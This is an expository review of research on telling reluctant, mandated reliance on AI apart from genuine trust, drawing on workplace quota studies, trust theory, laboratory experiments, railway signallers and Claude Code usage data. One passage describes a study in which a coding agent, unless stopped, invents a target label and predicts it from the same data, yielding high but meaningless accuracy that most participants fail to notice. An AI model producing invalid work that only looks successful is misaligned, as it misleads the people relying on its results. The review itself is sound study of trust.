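# Telling reluctant reliance on AI from genuine trust: behavioural signs and measures

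## What trust, reliance and endorsement mean, and why usage figures cannot separate them

People rely on AI reluctantly when they use a system that they have little trust in and would use less, or not at all, if some pressure went away. The pressure may be an employer's rule, the difficulty of switching to another product, or the fear of falling behind people who already use AI. Companies mostly track adoption by counting active users, return visits, queries, or tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process, and a common unit for billing). These counts measure behaviour, but not whether people trust the system or would still use it if they were free to stop.

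Suppose two salespeople at the same medical-device company use its AI assistant every working day. One uses it to prepare for hospital visits, because ten minutes with it replace most of an hour of searching through files. The other uses it because the company requires 200 queries a month and fines people who repeatedly fall short. At the end of the month, the log shows 200 queries for each of them.

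The rule in the fictional salespeople example comes from a real Chinese company, studied in *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026). In March 2025 the company opened an internal assistant to about 5,000 non-production employees, and only 14.8% of them tried it in the first month. The company then required at least 200 queries, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2% of average monthly pay for repeated ones. In April another 31.2% of employees used the tool for the first time. Among those who used it at all under this rule, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. The researchers also had the text of every query, and found that 31% of the queries were either exact repeats or unrelated to work. The counts alone would have suggested that the tool had caught on after a slow start.

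Other employers have set similar targets. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by token consumption, and some employees responded by automating tasks that nobody needed, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that a Meta employee built a leaderboard covering roughly 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Some firms require a set number of tokens or hours on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). By contrast, Microsoft has since capped its engineers' AI spending and told them that maximum use is not the goal, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing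 For’*. The press accounts of padding at Amazon rely on a few unnamed employees, so they show that it happens but not how often. Gong and colleagues provide a figure, but only for one firm.

### Trust, reliance and confidence

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gives the field's standard definition of trust: the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance, which some authors call dependence, is the behaviour of letting a system do or decide something, whatever one thinks of it.

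Lee and See placed trust and reliance at different points in a chain taken from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour (reliance) only as far as circumstances allow. They therefore wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. In their example, operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A mandate, by contrast, produces reliance without trust.

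Later reviews treat mandated use as a familiar case. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) discusses "reliance without trust", where the user has little or no trust in the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Yet researchers often use the word "trust" for both trust and reliance. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compared two experiments on explaining AI decisions to users. One team measured "trust" as the share of cases in which people followed the machine, and found that explanations raised it. The other team used a questionnaire and found no effect. Both teams thought they were studying trust, but the first had measured reliance. Scharowski and colleagues warn that researchers who record only behaviour may wrongly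 conclude that people trust the system. A company that looks only at its usage figures can make the same mistake.

Much of the recent work that Raees and Papangelis review is about appropriate reliance, which means following an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is different from endorsement, because a clerk can do it flawlessly and still wish the office had never bought the system.

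Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance differently. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will, while relying on them may mean only depending on their habits. Kant's neighbours are said to have set their clocks by his daily routine. Baier wrote that if he had slept in one morning, they would have been disappointed but not betrayed. She also wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust", giving the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, perhaps counting on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners.

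If trust needs good will, people may not be able to trust software at all. Scharowski and colleagues report the objection that objects know nothing of our vulnerability and so cannot intentionally betray us, which leaves only reliance. One reply is that users trust the people behind the system. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, describe trust in AI as trust in relationships with developers, deployers and lawmakers, with the AI as the go-between. On that view Baier's distinction is still useful in practice, because a user's reaction to failure gives evidence of what they expected, which a usage count does not. A user who feels let down by a company had expected it to look after their interests, while one who is unbothered and tries again the next day may have expected very little.

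The sociologist Niklas Luhmann added the element of choice. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000), he wrote that people have confidence when they form expectations without considering alternatives, as when they leave home each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose one action over others despite the chance of disappointment, as when they hire a babysitter or buy a used car. When things go wrong, people blame outside causes if they had confidence, but regret their own choice if they had trusted. Luhmann also thought that confidence can become trust once people find that they could avoid the relationship, and that trust can become confidence again once they come to think that their choices have no influence.

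By Luhmann's standard, the salesman with the quota does not trust the assistant, even if he thinks it is excellent, because he never chose it. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which requires no choice, so by their definition he can trust it. Their definition is more convenient here because it separates what a person thinks of a system from whether the person could stop using it. It therefore allows for someone who admires a tool but would still rather not use it.

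### Captive use and its causes

Use of AI is captive if it would stop or shrink without a particular constraint. It is endorsed if the user approves of it on reflection and would continue even if nobody required or pressured them to and nothing made it hard to leave. Both definitions are counterfactual because they concern what a person would do under conditions that may never arise, while a usage log records only what people did under the conditions they had.

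Three months into its mandate, the company that Gong and colleagues studied cut its target from 200 queries to 100, after branches reported that staff found 200 too time-consuming. Headquarters announced the change in a memo, which some branches took as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched at once, others followed later, and 15 kept enforcing the old target until the end of the year. The researchers could therefore compare employees under the lower target with colleagues still under the higher one in the same month. The lower target cut use by 29 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the drop, while the number of original, work-related queries hardly changed. Sales per salesperson rose by 7%.

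So roughly 30% of the traffic was captive to the higher target. Staff may not have endorsed the rest either, because they still had to make 100 queries, and the cluster of employees at exactly 200 moved down to exactly 100. Employees in the study who had taken up the assistant before any rule existed also made fewer queries once the target fell. The term "captive" therefore describes particular uses better than particular people, since the same employee may send 80 queries willingly and 120 only to reach the target.

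The test needs a limit on what counts as a constraint, since use of anything would fall if it stopped being useful. Speed and accuracy are merits of a system. A constraint is a pressure that would hold people in place even if the system served them no better than what they would otherwise choose. There are five main ones:

- A requirement. An employer, school or public office makes use compulsory, formally or otherwise. Amazon told staff that token counts would not affect performance reviews, but one employee quoted by The Decoder said that managers were looking at them anyway.
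- No alternative. This is the position of Baier's shoppers. Amugongo and colleagues point out that organisations deploy many AI systems where users have limited choice, voice or recourse.
- Switching costs. A person loses money, time, data, habits or skill by moving to a rival product, and may stay with a worse one for that reason.
- Other people's use. A freelance designer might happily work without AI if competitors did too, but cannot afford to be the only one. Permission to stop would not help her, because the constraint lifts only if the others stop as well. Economists speak of a product market trap when many people use a product for this reason and would prefer that it did not exist.
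- Compulsion or habit. Here the pressure comes from the user. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of questionnaires about AI use, describes a dependency scale, developed in six studies with 1,333 participants, that asks among other things about preoccupation with AI. The review recommends keeping it separate from measures of trust and of reliance.

Habit is the least clear of these, because people would choose many of their habits again if asked. A habit holds a person captive only when it has become inertia, meaning that they stay with an earlier choice they would not make today.

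### Four types of user

Crossing trust with freedom to leave gives four types. In the table, "free" means that no constraint is keeping the person's use up.

| | Free | Captive |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting | A saleswoman prepares visits with the assistant and would do so without any rule | A translator finds the agency's AI drafts accurate but would rather translate from scratch, and the agency pays only for correcting drafts |
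| Wary | A programmer pays for a coding assistant and tests everything it writes | A claims handler doubts the system's risk scores but cannot close a file without one |

All four people might use their systems every day. The claims handler is the case of reluctant reliance. The translator is easy to miss because she would score as satisfied on a survey about trust, but she would still stop using the drafts tomorrow if the agency let her.

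The programmer is easy to misread in the opposite way, because constant checking looks like discontent. Between people, it can be a sign of that. *Baier's Hume*, a commentary on Baier's philosophy, lists decline into constant vigilance, checking and testing as one of the ways trust goes wrong. But with a machine that makes mistakes, checking may be sensible. Lee and See called trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. If a coding assistant is right nine times out of ten and a bug would be expensive, a programmer with well-calibrated trust will test the code. She keeps using the assistant because testing its code takes her less time than writing her own, so she is a willing user.

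The absence of checking is just as ambiguous. An employee who repeats a query on the last day of the month to reach a quota has no reason to check an answer he never needed, yet a log of corrections would make him look very trusting. How much a person checks depends on both trust and what is at stake, and researchers need to interpret it alongside evidence of whether the person could stop using the AI.

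### From "many people use it" to "it is aligned with its users"

Companies infer from usage that a product is valuable, and sometimes that it is aligned, meaning that it serves the goals of the people it works for. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is a fairly careful example. The company wrote that it cares less about time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks how regularly they return, and treats repeat visits as a sign that the product is useful to them. It then says "Our goals are aligned with yours" and argues that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to subscribe for the long term. The claim about usefulness is modest and often true, but the claim about alignment needs much more support than the argument that people who benefit will subscribe, because people may also subscribe for other reasons.

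Revenue, like usage, can be taken as evidence of trust. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that OpenAI and Anthropic "represent real economic activity", since consumers and businesses pay for access to their models. Luria was responding to a worry about technology companies investing in one another, and customer payments are a good answer to that worry. They are weaker evidence that users trust the models, because when a business buys the subscription, the person who judged it worth the money is often not the person who has to work with it.

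Written out in full, the inference from wide use to alignment with users needs four premises:

1. The user chose the system.
2. Leaving was cheap.
3. The alternative with which the user compared the system is the relevant one.
4. The user judged the results correctly and approves of the use on reflection.

The constraints above undermine different premises. An employer's requirement removes the choice that premise 1 assumes. Lost data and skills make it hard to leave, which contradicts premise 2 even for a user who chose freely at the start. The less obvious cases involve premise 3. The freelance designer may be right that using AI is better than being the only designer without it, but that does not show whether she is better off than she would be if no designer had it. A customer whose bank has closed its phone line is comparing the chatbot with no help. This gap between use and endorsement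 could be common. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 55% of Americans said AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives, though some of them may hardly use it.

Premise 4 can fail even without outside pressure. Compulsive users may disapprove of their own use, and other people approve of results they have misjudged. Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A usage record for that day would have shown the system running continuously, with no complaints from the crew.

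## Laboratory experiments on trust and reliance

Laboratory researchers can ask volunteers how much they trust an automated aid and also record whether they use it, while a company with only a usage log has data only on use.

In the standard experiment, people do a task with help from an aid whose reliability the researcher has fixed, at 70% or 90%, for example. They fill in a questionnaire about the aid, and software logs when they use it. For *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) recruited 155 students to run a simulated warehouse. On one half of the screen, a truck slowly filled with packages, and students had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, they matched barcodes under time pressure. When the aid was on, "DISPATCH" appeared over the truck in red letters to tell them when to dispatch it, with two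 errors in every 15 trucks. Students tried the task with and without the aid, then chose whether to have it on for the next round. They then rated their trust in the aid and their confidence in doing the job by hand, each from 1 to 10.

Researchers record use in several ways, which can give different answers for the same person. Take an airport screener whose software sounds an alert when it detects a weapon in a bag:

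- Time engaged is the share of the shift during which the screener keeps the software on.
- Compliance means acting on an alert, here by opening the bag, whether or not it really holds a weapon.
- Reliance on silence means accepting the absence of an alert, here by letting the bag through. Many researchers call this simply "reliance", although the word also covers the use of automation in general.
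- Agreement is the share of bags on which the screener's final decision matches the software's.
- Switching after advice is how far people change their answer once they have seen the machine's. For numerical estimates, researchers calculate the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who values a house at £200,000, sees a machine estimate of £300,000 and settles on £250,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5.

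Compliance with alerts and reliance on silence can change separately. After many false alarms, people answer alerts slowly or not at all, but they may still relax when the system is quiet. After many misses, they start checking for themselves during quiet periods. Agreement with the system doesn't always show reliance, because a screener who would have opened the same bags without the software agrees with it every time without relying on it. Weight of advice avoids this problem by recording the person's first answer before they see the machine's.

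### Trust minus self-confidence

Early experiments put people in charge of a simulated industrial plant. In *Experimental studies of trust and human intervention in a process control simulation*, Muir and Moray (1996) found that operators' trust in the plant's automation depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's output.

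But trust in the machine is only half of the comparison that an operator has to make. In 1992 Lee and Moray proposed that the choice between automatic and manual control depends on trust in the automation and also on confidence in one's own ability to do the job by hand. In its simplest form, the rule is that people use automation when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. Here are four invented operators who follow it exactly, with both ratings out of 10:

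| Operator | Trust in the aid | Self-confidence | Trust minus self-confidence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | +1 | Uses the aid |
| B | 8 | 9 | −1 | Works by hand |
| C | 8 | 5 | +3 | Uses the aid |
| D | 3 | 6 | −3 | Works by hand |

Operator A expects the aid to fail often but expects to do even worse alone, so she relies on it. Operator B thinks the aid is very good but leaves it off. Anyone who inferred trust from the usage log would wrongly conclude that A trusts the aid more than B does. Of the other two operators, one trusts the aid and uses it, and the other is wary of it and leaves it off, so trust and use are uncorrelated across the four.

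Whether A's use is also captive depends on her alternatives. In the experiment, she can only use the aid or rely on her own poor skills. If she could pass the job to a skilled colleague, she might stop using the aid at once.

Lee's dissertation under Moray, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), tested the idea in a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias for or against automation accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in use of the controllers. That is a very good fit for a model of human behaviour, but some of it may come from operators repeating their earlier choices, because models of this type follow people from trial to trial and usually draw on what they did before.

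Patton's warehouse experiment had many more participants and gave a similar but looser result. Students who never chose the aid had much more self-confidence than trust. The gap was smaller among those who chose it once, and smallest among those who chose it both times. Trust ratings alone separated students who never used the aid from the rest, but not occasional users from constant ones. The rule is also not a strict threshold, since between 55% and 60% of the students switched the aid on even though, on average, they rated their own skill about a point higher. The students gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the aid to fit their choice. Patton mentions a similar early suggestion, that we come to trust the things we depend on because we want to.

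Self-confidence can also be wrong. Students dispatched 63% of trucks correctly in the easier version of the warehouse task and 57% in the harder one, but their confidence hardly changed. This matters for long-term users of AI, whose own skills may fade through disuse. People who notice the decline may rely on a system more and more without trusting it any more than before, while people who don't notice may switch it off when they most need its help.

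### A weak link across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that had measured both trust and reliance (which they call "dependence") to find out how closely the two are related. They called the average correlation across people "quite low" and concluded that people who trust automation more do not necessarily rely on it more.

Patton's dissertation contains an earlier version of the review, with the correlation coefficients. It covers 14 articles that measured trust by questionnaire and dependence by behaviour. The average correlation, weighted by the number of participants, was 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. If both follow a bell curve, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average trust will also show above-average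 dependence, compared with 50 by chance.

The individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, and the lowest came from Lee and Moray's 18 operators. That low result is compatible with the close fit that Lee obtained in the same line of research, because Lee's model tracked how each operator's use changed as that person's trust and self-confidence changed. Patton's correlations compare different people, who also vary in self-confidence and in how much they like automation generally, as the four invented operators do. A company that compares its heavy users with its light users is making the same kind of comparison as Patton.

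The 0.15 correlation between trust and use is only a rough estimate. Researchers often don't report this correlation, and Patton had to drop many papers for that reason. One study in the review reported its significant correlation but not its non-significant one, which may have raised the average. Poor questionnaires would lower it. The correlation may also depend on the type of automation. In a study with 360 participants, trust correlated with compliance at 0.30 when the automation did less of the work and at only 0.09 when it did more.

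Drzakowski gave 253 students an optional automatic screener in a simulated baggage check, and those who trusted it more used it more. In experiments that varied the reliability of automation, trust and dependence both tended to rise as the automation improved, but Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings rose about twice as fast as dependence. At that rate, an improvement that raised average trust by 20 points out of 100 would raise dependence by about 10.

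If the same ratio holds when a system gets worse, a company that tracks only usage will see about half of the damage. The experiments do not establish this, and people who have built their work around a system may be slower to stop using it than they were to start. Either way, trust ratings seem to change more than usage does when quality changes, so they are worth collecting.

### Pilots, drivers and office workers

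Recent experiments have tested people with more experience than the usual undergraduate participants. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 US Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, they handled four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications. They could hand any of these to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. They completed a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation beforehand, and another on this particular system after each trial.

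The researchers distinguished delegation, when an aviator switched on the automation unprompted, from what they called compliance, when the aviator did so after an on-screen prompt. Neither questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or total time engaged. The type of task mattered much more. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 opportunities and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when they felt overloaded. Their use of the automation did not differ noticeably between 70% and 90% reliability.

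An experiment with 17 people can detect only strong relationships. A researcher would need roughly 350 participants to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.15, so the aviators' results are consistent with Patton and Wickens's weak link or with no link. The effect of the job, however, was large enough to show up even in this small group. The prompts are also relevant outside aviation, since many products suggest an AI feature while people are busy. Accepting the suggestion at such moments may reflect a person's workload more than their opinion of the feature.

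In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) analysed videos of 25 drivers in a simulated automated car during eight near-collisions. They scored the position of the drivers' hands from 1, resting in the lap, to 5, at the top of the steering wheel, and took higher hands as a sign of lower trust. Two groups of drivers averaged 3.60 and 2.45, but their trust ratings did not differ significantly on either of two questionnaires. The researchers concluded that behaviour can reveal aspects of trust that questionnaires miss.

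However, the simulated car behaved identically for both groups, and only the instructions differed. The researchers had told the first group to keep their hands on the wheel and the second to be ready to take over if asked. The drivers with higher hands may simply have been following instructions, which Petkac and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the difference. Another of their results also counts against using hand position to measure trust. In the second group, drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, although higher hands were supposed to indicate less trust. That was the only significant correlation among many that they tested, so it could be due to chance. Still, the experiment resembles a workplace mandate on a small scale, because a rule changed what people did while their reported trust stayed about the same.

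In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) asked 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company to complete a real hiring test for data scientists in 30 minutes, using a coding agent. The task was to predict which employees would leave a firm, but the data contained no record of who had left. Unless participants intervened, the agent would invent a "leaver" label from some of the data and then predict the label from the same data, which produced high but meaningless accuracy scores. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 submitted work with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

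Before the task, participants rated their trust in AI for data science and their comfort in delegating such work to it. Those with higher scores were afterwards more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), more engaged (0.62) and more satisfied with the AI (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. The sample is too small to rule out a modest link with quality, but the pattern suggests that satisfaction scores partly measure attitudes users already had. Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were not very reliable either. The 12 with less data-science expertise tended to overestimate beforehand how involved they would be in the work, by about one point on a five-point scale.

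One participant closely resembled operator A in the table. She was a designer with little experience of data science and the lowest trust score in the study. "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to," she told the researchers. She finished 63% of the task, more than the median participant, so she would look like a productive user in the session log. But she then gave the lowest possible ratings to her confidence in the output and to her own success. A software engineer with almost as little trust in AI, but more relevant expertise, refused to have the agent build anything and submitted nothing that earned marks for completeness. Two people are too few to establish a rule, but they differ in the way Lee and Moray's idea would predict.

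### Whether behaviour can measure trust

The designer's case supports Scharowski and colleagues' warning against inferring trust from behaviour. They add that researchers who collect only trust ratings may wrongly assume that people will act on that trust. In one experiment they cite, participants rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

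Researchers who favour behavioural measures have practical reasons. A driver cannot fill in a form during a near-collision, and stopping people to ask interrupts the task. Petkac and colleagues point out that by the end of the session, drivers' memory of how much they trusted the car may have faded. These problems with questionnaires do not show that hand position measures trust. To interpret it that way, a researcher needs to know what else could have caused the behaviour, and in the driving study an instruction was an obvious possible cause.

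Where people look may indicate trust better than what they use. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it. Patton calculated an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and visual monitoring, about twice as strong as the link between trust and use. Looking takes little effort, and employers seldom set quotas for it. But the average comes from only two studies with 41 participants in total. When Patton included a third study, in which people had to click to see more information, the average weakened to −0.14 because the more trusting participants in that study checked more. People may also watch a machine closely because the stakes are high, as with the programmer who tests every line of an assistant's code.

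Questionnaires also have problems. Jian and colleagues published the most widely used one, the Trust in Automation Scale, in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive", "The system is reliable" and "I am familiar with the system". Jian and colleagues thought of trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, but later analyses have found two related factors, so a single average can hide a mixture of the two. The familiarity item fits poorly with the others, which makes sense because people can be very familiar with a system they distrust.

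In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) noted that researchers had used the scale for over 20 years with relatively little validation, so they set out to validate it. They showed 540 people short descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing phone plans, that had worked well or badly, or fairly or unfairly. Trust scores were much higher for the applications that had worked well or fairly. Trust scores and a few background variables together explained over 70% of the variation in whether people said they would use the application.

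That is far from the 2% in Patton's review of actual behaviour, partly because McGrath and colleagues asked about intentions. Their participants read about an imaginary product and said in the same sitting whether they could trust it and whether they would follow its recommendation, which are nearly the same question. They had no workload, no skills to compare with the machine's and no reason to use a product they disliked. The scale seems to measure opinions of a system well, but its link to behaviour is much less certain, and none of its 12 items covers whether respondents chose the system or would rather be without it.

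Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared two common trust scales and found that they measure different things. Petkac and colleagues, who used the same scales, describe the two constructs as only weakly related. If so, the scales cannot both be close proxies for reliance, and a correlation between "trust" and use depends partly on which scale the researcher chose.

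### Free to switch it off

Participants in these experiments could nearly always refuse the aid. Patton's students chose whether to use it, the aviators could take back any job with a mouse click, and the software engineer declined to let the agent build anything. The pressures on them came from the task, such as a time limit, a hard problem or a lack of skill. No manager counted their queries, they would not lose years of saved work by stopping, and they did not have to worry about competitors who used the aid. The aviators' sessions lasted two hours at most.

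Patton cites a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir, who proposed that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have less freedom to decide. If they are right, the average correlation of 0.15 was measured under conditions that strengthen the link, and usage would be an even weaker sign of trust in workplaces where the system is compulsory.

Patton also predicts the effects of reluctant reliance in a demanding job. Operators who must depend on a system they distrust would feel more stress and might watch it more closely, leaving less attention for their other work. An experimenter could test this by giving half of the participants an aid they cannot turn off, then comparing their stress, glances at the aid and performance on a second task with those of participants who are free to refuse it. A two-hour session would still imitate a job poorly, whereas people such as railway signallers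 already work every day with automation they did not choose.

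## Observation of people who must work with a system

When everyone has to use the same system, researchers can still observe how often people check its work, overrule it, or keep another way of doing the same job. These habits are mostly evidence about trust. It is harder to observe whether people would keep the system if they could drop it, because few ever get the choice.

### Railway signallers

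On parts of the British rail network, a system called Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets train routes from the timetable. When trains run late, its algorithms determine which goes first. Signallers supervise it and remain responsible for sending each train the right way at the right time. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to judge from experience when to step in. They can switch it off entirely, but earlier research found that they rarely do so except during extreme disruption. More often, they disable it over one stretch of track or set a route by hand before ARS can.

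In a study published in 2018, observers sat with 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All had used ARS for at least five years. Three were on duty twice, making 24 sessions. Each session ran from 4.30 to 6 p.m., so that people at the same workstation would face almost the same trains. Every five seconds, the observer noted what the signaller was doing, producing more than 1,000 entries per session. "Quiet time" covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as chatting, reading a newspaper or making tea. At one centre, signallers also operated level crossings by CCTV.

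| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the screens | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4% | 21% |

The signaller chose to work without ARS in only one of the 24 sessions, so a usage log would have shown almost universal adoption. The signallers' opinions were much more mixed. After the session, each rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. The average answer to "I trust ARS" was neutral, and three people strongly disagreed. All the signallers agreed that ARS performs well when trains run normally, but they had little faith in it during disruption, and most thought it less competent than themselves.

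To find out whether trust was related to behaviour, the researchers compared signallers at the same workstation and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for each activity. They excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption, leaving 19 people. The eight who intervened least reported more trust in ARS than the five who intervened most, and were more likely to agree that they understood how it works and why it makes its decisions.

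Time spent watching the screens did not differ between the groups on any statement, although the researchers had expected distrustful signallers to watch more. One likely reason is that watching is part of the job, whatever a signaller thinks of ARS. Nobody left their workstation for as long as three minutes. The observers also noticed that signallers tended to sit up between interventions and lean back during quieter spells. The total watching time combines the two, so it may hide a difference in how closely people were watching. The lack of a difference between groups is also in line with the weak link between trust and visual monitoring in Patton's review.

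The result for interventions is suggestive, but it rests on 13 people. The researchers tested 19 statements against three activities, making 57 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three of those would look significant even if trust were unrelated to behaviour. They found nine, seven of them for interventions. That is more than chance would normally produce, but people tend to answer similar statements in similar ways, so a few unusual signallers could account for several of the results. None of the nine would pass the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, even if it counted only the 19 tests for a single activity. One signaller also intervened much more in one session than in another at the same workstation, though trains were running smoothly on both days, so ninety minutes may be too short to establish anyone's habits.

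The two groups differed most consistently on understanding and did not differ on competence, so if the pattern is real, signallers who intervene often may not think ARS makes bad decisions. A signaller who cannot predict what ARS will do may set a route by hand even when ARS would have chosen the same one. Better training, or a display of the next planned route, might then reduce interventions even if ARS's decisions did not improve.

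One of the 19 statements, "I have a personal preference for using ARS", comes close to measuring endorsement. Low and high interveners did not differ significantly in their responses to it. The groups are too small to rule out a difference, but the study gives no evidence that the people who overrule ARS most often would rather work without it.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Software companies can observe far more people than a researcher can in person, though usually without asking them what they think. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a coding agent that can edit files and run programs. By default, users must approve each action before the agent takes it, but they can choose to approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt the agent while it works.

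Anthropic compared users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

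Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, whereas people who have turned on automatic approval have to interrupt to stop a mistake. Automatic approval can't simply be a sign of trust and interruption a sign of distrust, because experienced users would then seem to trust the agent both more and less than beginners do.

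Suppose, for illustration, that users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they let actions run automatically. If a fifth of all turns run on automatic approval, the overall interruption rate is 5%. If two-fifths do, it is 9%. Automatic approval and interruptions could therefore rise together without users becoming more watchful in either mode. But this example relies on a very wide gap between the two modes, so other changes probably contribute. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and have better instincts about when to step in.

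Interruptions also have many causes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the code. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate. But a company that counted every interruption as a complaint would misclassify some satisfied users as dissatisfied.

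Anthropic says the gradual rise in automatic approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that default settings could also explain it. Everyone starts with manual approval, so some beginners may approve each step only because they haven't yet changed the setting. When they later switch to automatic approval, they may have learned to configure the product without changing their opinion of the agent.

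Selective dropout could produce the same rise. If 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically, the other 80 never do, and 50 of those 80 quit, the share on automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their behaviour. The experienced group in Anthropic's data must be highly selected. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. To separate learning from dropout, an analyst would need to follow the same people over time and compare those who stayed with those who left.

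When an employer requires the tool, dissatisfied staff can't drop out, so they remain in the data and keep approving each step by hand. Automatic approval might therefore rise more slowly at such a company than among paying individuals, even if both groups had the same opinion of the agent. Anthropic's figures do not separate developers who chose Claude Code from those whose employers chose it for them.

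Supervision also depends on the complexity of the task. Among customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones. This difference probably doesn't mean that people trust agents more with harder work. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving every step becomes less feasible as the number of steps grows.

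People can also intervene less because there is less to correct. This may have happened among Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### An HR tool with the old system still running

If an employer keeps an old system when it introduces a new one, it can see which one people use for each task. Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees as it introduced an AI search tool for human resources (HR) questions, on subjects such as insurance and travel claims. The tool writes an answer with links to its sources when it has enough material. The older search system, which finds articles, stayed available. The researchers analysed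 search logs from both systems, surveyed 25 employees and interviewed ten people.

Of the 25 survey respondents, 19 used the new tool at least weekly, but 14 still used the old system that often. Only three preferred the old system overall, so at least 11 of its regular users had other reasons for using it. Interviewees said the old system was familiar and predictable, and they sometimes wanted the exact wording of an article. When a question was personal or complicated, they might go to a colleague, a manager or the HR department. Keeping a fallback was part of their ordinary routine, and most of those who did so seem to have been content with the new tool.

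The respondents found the new tool clearly more helpful than the old one (3.76 against 3.12 out of 5), but trusted it only slightly more (3.92 against 3.72). They could see that it saved time but still doubt whether its answers were complete, current or relevant to their own case. One interviewee said, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer", and described consulting managers, colleagues, friends and a spouse before a big decision, in conversations that the tool's log would not record.

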